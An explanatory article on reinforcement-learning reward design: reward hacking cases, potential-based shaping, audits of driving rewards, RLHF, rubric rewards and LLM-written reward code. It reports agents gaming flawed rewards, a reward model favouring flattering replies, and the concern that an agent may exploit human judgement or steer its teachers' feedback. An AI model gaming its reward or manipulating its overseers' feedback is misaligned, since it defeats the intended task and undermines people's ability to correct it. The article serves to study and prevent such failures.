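An exhaustive search was possible because the reward had only four numbers and simulating a lifetime takes little compute. Designers can't run 3,240 winters in an office building, so they usually write a reward by hand, train an agent and see what it does.

### Reward hacking

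Sometimes an agent earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want, which is called reward hacking. In the standard example, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race.

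Suppose, for example, that the course takes two minutes and has 20 targets worth 10 points each. Completing it and hitting each target once earns 200 points. If three of the targets reappear every five seconds, circling among them earns 30 points every five seconds, or 720 points in two minutes. An algorithm that maximises points will keep circling if it discovers this strategy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that calling such behaviour "reward hacking" unfairly blames the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed objective. The paper describes circling as a common pattern, in which the agent repeatedly collects a reward for progress without reaching the goal.

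Such loopholes persist in current benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards that ship with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of the learning algorithm, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, which earned a comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. In a simulation of robots that care for patients, one policy scored well at scratching an itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. There were only two raters, both co-authors, but the force measurement and the rewards earned by the handwritten policies do not depend on their opinion.

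### How one weight decides the outcome

A reward can also go wrong without any trick on the agent's part. Let the invented heating agent's reward for a day be

reward = −energy − w × discomfort

where w is a weight that a person chooses. On day A the agent heats from early morning, on day B it leaves the heating off, and on day C it heats shortly before the staff arrive.

| Day | Energy | Discomfort | Reward at w = 1 | Reward at w = 2 | Reward at w = 3 |
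|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| B | 0 | 30 | −30 | −60 | −90 |
| C | 25 | 6 | −31 | −37 | −43 |

Day B beats day C when 30w < 25 + 6w, which means w < 1.04. Day C beats day A when 25 + 6w < 40, which means w < 2.5. The cold day (B) therefore ranks first when w is below 1.04, the compromise (C) when w is between 1.04 and 2.5, and the warm, expensive day (A) when w is above 2.5.

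If the engineer picks w = 1 because it looks neutral, a perfect learner leaves the heating off. Its learning curve still rises smoothly to the best possible value, so the training record doesn't show the mistake. A weight of 1 isn't neutral anyway, because its effect depends on the units. If the meter reports megajoules instead of kilowatt-hours, every energy figure is 3.6 times as large and the two thresholds move to 3.75 and 9. Knox and colleagues propose money as the common unit for driving rewards. In the office, w would then be the price the operator would pay to avoid one unit of discomfort. The operator can at least discuss that price with the staff, who may name a higher one.

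### Adding hints without changing the goal

Rewards given only for the final outcome are often too rare for an agent to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for steps in the right direction, a practice called reward shaping. The agent may then pursue these smaller rewards instead of the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

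r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the new return is

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. As long as Φ stays bounded and γ is below 1, everything cancels except the first potential:

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot choose where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount on average and the best policy remains the best.

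Suppose an engineer wants to encourage the hypothetical heating agent to warm the building and adds 1 point to the reward for every degree gained. The agent can now earn a point by letting the temperature fall from 21 to 20 degrees and heating the room back to 21. If each cycle loses 0.6 points for using more energy than holding the temperature steady, the agent still gains 0.4 points per cycle, so the best policy is to cool and reheat the room repeatedly.

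With the temperature as the potential and γ = 0.99, warming from 20 to 21 degrees earns 0.99 × 21 − 20 = 0.79. Cooling back earns 0.99 × 20 − 21 = −1.20. Discounted to the start, the two steps total 0.79 − 1.188 = −0.398. Staying at 20 degrees for two steps earns −0.20 twice, which also comes to −0.398 after discounting. Moving back and forth between the two temperatures therefore earns no more from the potential than staying at 20 degrees, and the energy it uses lowers its total reward.

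Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. They traced several well-known shaping bugs to hints that lacked this form.

The cancellation assumes that the trajectory continues forever. If an episode ends after T steps, the sum keeps the term γᵀΦ(s_T), and the agent gains by finishing in a state with high potential. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a badly chosen potential can still slow learning.

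### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them in detail, largely by writing to their authors. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping. For instance, they encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane or to avoid changing lanes, although a lane change may be the safest response to an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of those 13 were among the ten studied in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

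In one test, which required no training, Knox and colleagues calculated the return for a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the calculation, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed had the higher return.

A harder test asks how much risk the reward tolerates. Let p be the probability of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

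G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

In an invented example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Driving and staying parked then have equal expected returns when the probability of success, p, is 5/6, which means five successful trips for every crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and a crashed car covers half a trip, the break-even point is one crash every 55 kilometres. To raise it to one crash every million kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of about a million.

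Under even the strictest of the nine published reward functions, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is irrelevant.

Knox and colleagues accept that a huge crash penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly never to leave the car park. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives acceptably, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Either way, the designer has recorded the true penalty and uses any lower one only as a training aid.

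Eight author teams described how they arrived at their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Only one of the ten papers fully specified the problem, with the reward function, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and length of a time step. Without the last three, a reader cannot tell how far ahead the agent looks or how much weight it gives a penalty. These papers date from 2021 or earlier and describe research prototypes.

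Knox and colleagues object to trial and error when the designer redefines the task because one algorithm has trouble with it. They accept trial and error for hints that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and when watching the agent changes the designer's idea of what the task requires.

### Experts at work

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design reward functions. Most were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its hyperparameters for the hungry-and-thirsty grid, with a bonus for the ten best agents. After the first 12 participants struggled, the researchers shrank the grid from 36 squares to 16.

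To check the final rewards, the researchers computed an approximately optimal policy for each one and for the plain fitness measure, then compared the policies' average fitness over 100 test episodes. Of the 30 rewards, 25 matched the plain measure when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 people (53%) had written a reward that did not describe the task.

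Participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest a reason. Of the 30, 83% ranked the states by how good each one seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty and −1.0 for both hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays at the water can collect 0.3 again and again, while a walk to the food risks thirst and a run of −1.0 on the way back, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. The best function found by Singh and colleagues gives a slightly negative reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the agent gains nothing by waiting at the water.

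*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a way to handle such errors. It treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable mainly in the situations the designer had in mind. An agent can then act cautiously in other situations. The participants' rewards that worked for one layout and failed for another fit this description well.

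Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, in which a reward suits one algorithm and fails with others. They retrained every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They counted a final choice as overfitted if one of the person's discarded rewards did much better with at least one of the three. This happened to 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. One participant discarded a reward that produced 138,092 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with the DDQN algorithm, and submitted one that produced 1,031. The criterion is easy to meet, since a final choice only has to do much worse with one of the three algorithms, and the retraining didn't use the participants' own settings.

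The computer experiments are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by fitness, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a function's rank under one discount factor was almost no help in predicting its rank under the other. For 107 functions that participants had written, the correlations between rankings under different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one function, the agent averaged 46 fed steps per episode when trained with DDQN, but only about one fed step every 47 episodes when trained with another algorithm, A2C.

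Under Singh and colleagues' definition, none of this is a fault, because the best reward should depend on the learner. It becomes a fault when the team later changes the algorithm or uses the same reward to decide which algorithm is better. Booth and colleagues therefore advise defining one reward as a fixed statement of the task and another as a hyperparameter that the team may tune to help the agent learn.

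The second definition was hardly necessary for this grid. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain fitness measure, and for two of them it was the best of the 107 rewards. Still, 97% of the participants added hints. One small grid cannot show how often this happens elsewhere, but the participants had an easier task than most designers because someone had already told them exactly what counted as success.

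### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Even when nobody can write fitness as a formula, a subject-matter expert can often say which of two trajectories is better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which uses such judgements to score reward functions.

The expert compares pairs of trajectories. The designer computes the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward and discount factor, and counts how often the two orderings agree:

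σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the expert. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Computing it requires no training because the trajectories already exist.

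Suppose the hypothetical building's operator ranks the three heating days C, A, B. That gives three pairs and no ties.

| w | Order under the reward | Pairs that agree | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, A | 1 of 3 | −1/3 |
| 1.2 | C, B, A | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | C, A, B | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 3 | A, C, B | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |

The weights 1.2 and 3 receive the same score, although an agent choosing among these days would pick the operator's favourite with a weight of 1.2 and the operator's second choice with a weight of 3. The coefficient counts disagreements and ignores how serious they are. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example with the same returns as above (10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash) and a fourth option that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes. That option has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying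 parked, and most people would object to that. The other five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is still fairly high, at 0.67.

Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. The trajectories must also differ enough to expose a fault. In the hungry-and-thirsty grid, scores from 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

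### Does the score help designers?

In the 2025 study, each of 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two ready-made reward functions for the grid, both with and without the coefficient. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. Three participants made no mistakes even without help.

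The comparison favours the coefficient in one respect. The "expert" ranking came from the grid's own fitness measure, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better, so the coefficient revealed part of the correct answer. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to produce, which the study did not count.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land on a pad between two flags. One co-author played the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the return their current weights gave each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on the final weights with five seeds each.

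Agents trained on rewards from the six participants who had the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the five who worked without it. Participants with the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower. They still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

With so few people, one participant can change the result. In the group without the coefficient, the mean and the standard error were both 0.20, which is what five scores would give if one person succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never. If one more person in that group had succeeded as often, its average would have doubled to about 40%. The reported p-value, 0.042, appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 1, which includes zero. Both studies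 favor the coefficient, and the second isolates the effect of showing one extra number. They make the coefficient worth trying but don't show how much it helps. Lunar Lander's standard reward produced a landing every time, so even the participants who saw the coefficient fell well short of it.

In both studies, a person remained in charge of the weights. A program can instead learn the reward function from the expert's comparisons, or a language model can write it, but either way, the reward function still needs checking.

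### Checks before training

Most of the checks that Knox and colleagues recommend can be done in an afternoon with a spreadsheet. The designer first writes down what counts as success, separately from the reward, along with the discount factor, the step length and the rules for ending an episode. Comparing the success criteria with the reward's terms shows what the reward omits. The hypothetical heating reward has no term for wear on the boiler, so the agent isn't penalized for switching the boiler on and off every 15 minutes. The comparison also shows what the reward counts twice. A penalty for each complaint would overlap with the penalty for discomfort, because cold rooms cause complaints.

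Next, the designer scores a few trajectories by hand, including doing nothing, the worst plausible accident and any loop that collects a reward repeatedly. Day B is the do-nothing case for the heating agent, and scoring it at w = 1 immediately reveals the fault. If the reward contains hints, the designer checks that they are potential-based.

The heating reward shows why risk needs its own test. At w = 2 the coefficient is 1, but suppose the forecast is mild and the agent can leave the heating off. If the forecast is right, the reward is 0. If it is wrong, the day becomes day B, with a reward of −60. The agent can instead choose day C, with a certain reward of −37. Leaving the heating off has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a cold day is below 37/60, or about 62%, a risk few operators would accept.

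A larger weight does not solve this, because the threshold, (25 + 6w)/30w, stays above 20% however large w becomes. The designer has to change the form of the reward. If the designer squares the discomfort and sets the weight to 0.4, the three days score −40, −360 and −39.4. This keeps the operator's order of C, A, B, and the agent now gambles only when the chance of a cold day is below 39.4/360, or 11%.

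For a small or simplified version of the task, a computer can approximate the best policy directly, without any learning, as Booth and colleagues did for all 12 layouts of their grid. If that policy behaves badly, this points to the reward rather than the learning algorithm. Repeating the calculation with other discount factors shows whether the best behaviour depends on the discount factor.

Layouts that look easy can also be useful in such a test. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes new environments to a designer to expose faults in a reward. In tests with a simulated designer, it led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by a rule of thumb for difficulty. One of the most revealing environments was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the flawed reward led the automated car to crash. The test set for the heating agent should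 therefore include a mild day in April as well as the coldest week of January.

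## Deriving the reward from human judgements or a language model

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The operator of the hypothetical office building could rank three heating days without knowing what weight to put on discomfort. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses such rankings to check a reward a person wrote. A program can also use them to produce the reward, by searching for a function that gives the same rankings. When an agent then trains on that function, researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011.

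The method suits behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily define or demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Few people could write a formula for a good backflip or steer the robot's joints through one, but most can say which of two video clips looks more like one. The procedure has five steps:

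1. The agent acts in its environment. A program cuts the trajectories into clips one or two seconds long and selects pairs of clips.
2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A program fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the answers so far.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward.
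5. As the agent's behaviour changes, the program selects new pairs from it and sends them to the person.

The steps run side by side, so the agent keeps training while the person is still answering.

Step 3 relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the reward model's outputs over the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

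P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Suppose the reward model for the invented heating agent gives day C, with its late start to the heating, a total reward of 2.0, and the warm, expensive day A a total reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the operator prefers day C is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82. The loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20 if the operator picks day C and −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.70 if the operator picks day A. Fitting adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over all answers, so an unexpected answer changes the reward model more than an expected one.

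Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the prediction from 0.82 to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.05 ≈ 0.79 and caps all predictions at 0.95, which limits the effect of a careless click.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the clips have the same length, adding 5 to the reward of every step leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. This is harmless when all episodes last equally long, but if the agent can end an episode early, a constant bonus on every step encourages it to continue and a constant penalty encourages it to stop, regardless of what the person wanted. Christiano and colleagues removed episodes of varying length from their tasks, though they did so because ending an episode after a fall already gives the agent information about the goal.

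### The experiments of 2017

To measure how well this works, Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward of eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games from the agent and used it only to score the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair.

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. On the Atari games, 5,500 labels gave mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat one trained on the real score, because random driving rarely passes another car and the contractors had rewarded any progress towards passing one. The robot results with human labels come from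 a single run per task, and on two of the eight tasks a member of the research team provided the labels. Team members also made the 900 comparisons for the backflip, in under an hour.

In another test, the researchers collected all the labels at the start. Agents playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had been trained only on labels from early play, so it captured only part of what winning requires. This is reward hacking again, but with a learned reward instead of a written one. The main defence is to keep collecting labels on the agent's current behaviour.

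It was less clear which pairs to show. The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and chose the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### From robots to language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward model gave each response a score, and the difference between two scores again determined the predicted odds that a labeller would prefer one response to the other.

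The training also had to keep the policy from drifting into text that the reward model scored wrongly. OpenAI started from a model already trained on examples of good responses and subtracted a penalty for moving away from it:

score = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting model. A person sets β. The policy with the highest expected score gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under π₀ times exp(r/β).

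Suppose a model has two possible replies, a plain one with probability 0.99 and a flattering one with probability 0.01. The reward model mistakenly gives the flattering reply a reward of 3 and the plain one 2. With β = 1, the flattering reply's probability rises to about 2.7%, but with β = 0.1 it rises to 99.6%. A small error in the reward model can therefore determine the model's behaviour when β is small. A large β limits the effect of such errors, but it limits real improvements in the same way.

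### What people still decide

Deriving a reward from human judgements requires someone to choose the labellers. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) observes that rewards have come from game designers, researchers, subject-matter experts and large groups of non-experts, and asks what follows when the people who shape the reward are not the people affected by the agent. In the invented office, these could be the operator, who pays for the gas, and the staff, who sit in the cold.

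Fitting a reward to everyone's pooled answers can produce an agent that ignores the minority's preference. If 60% of the answers favour a warm, expensive day over a cooler, cheaper one, the best fit is a difference in reward of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. An agent that maximises this reward and has only those two options chooses the warm day every time, and never the day favoured by the other 40% of answers. A larger or smaller majority for the warm day would change the difference in reward but not the agent's choice.

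Labellers can only reward what they see. The standard robot benchmarks penalise large motor torques, but labellers cannot see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their tasks. If the heating agent's labellers saw a chart of room temperatures without the gas bill, the reward model would have no basis for penalising an agent that heats an empty building all night. Clip length also matters. The reward model learned more per comparison from two-second clips than from single frames, and labellers needed time to work out what was happening in very short clips.

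The instructions given to labellers can change the result as much as the labels do. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the contractors read one sentence telling them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. That instruction worked as reward shaping, and their labels produced a better agent than labels computed from the true reward, even though the true reward already included a bonus for staying upright.

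The designers also choose β and decide when to stop collecting labels. Researchers disagree about whether this process brings an agent closer to what people want. Kaufmann and colleagues list the objections that an agent may learn to exploit mistakes in human judgement or to influence its teachers into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

### Automatic checkers and written rubrics

Developers of language models also use rewards that people don't have to supply for each answer. Some come from automatic checkers, such as graders that rerun a program's tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that these checkers are useful only when there is a right answer to check against.

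For questions without one, a second language model, the judge, grades the answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. An automatic checker is then a rubric with a single criterion.

In one example, a doctor asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe recommendation is about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one about avoiding a known pitfall (0.9), for a total weight of 5.3.

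Suppose a model calculates the 780 correctly but recommends giving all of it at once. It fails the criteria on the safe dose, partial correction and the danger of overcorrection. If the judge credits it for the formula, the calculation steps and the patient's data, it still scores 2.4/5.3 ≈ 0.45. Training would make this answer more likely whenever the model's other attempts at the question scored lower. Because the reward is a weighted sum, good arithmetic can make up for a dangerous dose. To prevent that, the rubric's author would have to let one failed criterion set the whole reward to zero.

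Gunjal and colleagues compared ways of producing the reward by using each to train the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own impression, on a scale from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
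| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which had worked better than the weighted sum in the main experiments. A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the result by about 8 points, and the two together raised it by 12. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method has a significant lead over reference answers, but the lead is only 0.3 points and the paper gives no measure of spread, so the result cannot support that claim. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it favours models trained with rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over the judge's own impression was up to 7%,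 compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' only when the model could consult a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. The expert's knowledge still entered the reward, through the answer instead of the criteria. Weights made little difference in a separate test, where rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8% and rubrics with them scored 37.2%.

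More recent work combines the two kinds of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites one study in which using checkers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Another study it cites used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that a checker would have accepted because their final answers were correct. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, October 2026) proposes rubrics guided by subject-matter experts as rewards for language-model agents.

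### Language models that write reward code

Judging every step of a robot's movement with a language model would be slow and expensive. The model can instead write the reward once, as a short program that runs at every step. Eureka, which Park and colleagues adapted to design observations and actions, was built to generate these reward programs.

In Eureka, a language model reads the task description and the environment's source code, then writes a batch of reward programs. Eureka trains a policy with each one and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task. It then sends the model a summary of how each term of that reward changed during training. For example, if the term for reaching a button rose while the term for pressing it stayed at zero, the summary shows which term to rewrite. The model uses this summary to write a new batch, and the cycle repeats. *A Bird's-Eye View of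 Iterative Reward Design* shows a round on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. All eight rewards ran without errors, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

Eureka needs a task score to choose the best reward program, and a task like driving well may not have one. REvolve instead has people compare videos of the trained policies and converts their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale, where a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning the next comparison. REvolve keeps several separate populations of reward programs. The language model alters one program or combines two, and the new program joins its population if its rating is at least the population's average. People can add written criticism, which goes into the model's next prompt.

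Christiano's method uses people's answers to train a neural network that is hard to read. REvolve uses them to select among reward programs, so an engineer can open the winning program and find, for example, that it has no term for braking distance. Each comparison in REvolve takes far more computing time, though, because the policies in the videos have to finish training first.

### Comparing the methods

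Each of these systems came with its own tests, models and training settings, which made their results hard to compare. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under the same conditions. It compared six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four.

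REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. On the fourth, HumanoidBench, it did worse than RDA, which uses a vision-language model to rate frames from a video of the policy. No other method was consistently better than the rest. In this comparison, REvolve ran without human feedback and ranked its policies by the benchmarks' own measures, so the result supports its search method but does not show whether human preferences help.

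The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, on nine tasks with five seeds. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy;
- giving the language model its feedback as a summary;
- judging candidates by task success;
- letting the model see the last four turns of its own work.

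The other 26, including several the researchers had invented, had small or uncertain effects. With 30 tests and 95% intervals, chance alone would make about one useless choice look helpful, so one of the four may be a fluke.

A combination of a few simple choices did better than any published method. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations and chose one, ERA-U, that raised the success rate on four development tasks by 0.21. A variant, ERA-S, ranks candidates by the benchmark's own measures. The two methods ranked first and second over all 21 tasks, and the ranking held when the researchers excluded the development tasks.

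Repeated revision helped less than the design of these systems would lead one to expect. In a separate experiment, Eureka was limited to 16 candidates for each of ten robot-arm tasks. On seven tasks, writing all 16 at once worked as well as revising them over several rounds. Feedback helped on the other three, which were among the harder tasks. LIMEN's searches depended much more on feedback, but LIMEN also had to design the observations.

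Revising the rewards did not bring them closer to the benchmarks' handwritten rewards. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance between the revised and handwritten rewards shrank significantly in one and grew in ten. Closeness to the handwritten reward did not predict a higher score, which fits Singh and colleagues' argument that the best reward for a learner can differ from the designer's measure of success.

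### What two raters saw

All these rankings rest on benchmark scores. To check them, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated on five-point scales how fully each had completed its task. For most clips they also rated naturalness, meaning how closely the behaviour matched what they expected. The table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both rescaled from 0 to 1.

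| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care robot) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations have opposite explanations. On Assistax, the raters scored policies too high because they could see the arm reach the patient but often couldn't see whether the tool made contact, while the benchmark's reward was based on better information. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark's reward was too high because it is given for moving forward in an upright posture, and the raters did not regard the result as walking. They called all nine of the policies with the highest reference reward unnatural, and gave the lowest possible mark in 70 of their 73 naturalness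 ratings for that benchmark.

More human ratings would therefore help on HumanoidBench, while Assistax needs better camera angles or contact-force readings. A model that judges from video has the same difficulty. On policies with high benchmark scores, Claude Opus 5's ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, nearly twice the average human error. Methods such as RDA that rely on a model's ratings may lose useful guidance once the policies become good.

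The raters were co-authors of the paper, so they knew the purpose of the study and were more familiar with the tasks than most people, although they did not know which method had produced a clip. They overlapped on only 24 clips for completion, with a correlation of 0.83 between their ratings, and on 17 for naturalness, with a correlation of 0.54. HumanoidBench contributed just two tasks, and the interval around its correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.47. Outside raters might well disagree with them about a slightly stiff arm movement, but are less likely to accept a humanoid that flails its limbs as a good example of walking.

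### Preferences over imagined trajectories

Christiano's method, Eureka and REvolve all have to run policies before anyone can judge them. Running a policy that sets insulin doses or pandemic lockdowns may be dangerous or very slow. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a method that learns a reward from trajectories nobody has run.

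In the first stage, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as a person with a stake in the task and the other as a facilitator. They agree on a few measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown, and on a plausible range for each. In the second stage, a program generates artificial trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. A labeller compares pairs of trajectories that differ in at most two features, which makes them easier to compare, and the program then fits a weight for each feature.

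The hypothetical heating reward, −energy − w × discomfort, illustrates such a comparison. The operator's preference for day C over days A and B already places w between 1.04 and 2.5. The program invents two more days, one with 30 units of energy and 4 of discomfort, and the other with 24 of energy and 7 of discomfort. If the operator prefers the first, then 30 + 4w < 24 + 7w, so w must be above 2, which rules out about two thirds of the remaining range. EARS looks for pairs like this, where the preferred day depends most on which of the remaining possible weights is used.

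Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway traffic, with two ground-truth rewards for each. They evaluated the learned rewards with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on 500 real trajectories. With 2,000 noisy preferences derived from the ground truth, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic task and 0.74 and 0.71 on insulin. These scores somewhat overstate its performance. The ground truth applies only to real trajectories, so the researchers had to build a substitute to label imagined ones, and they fitted that substitute to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories used for the final measurement.

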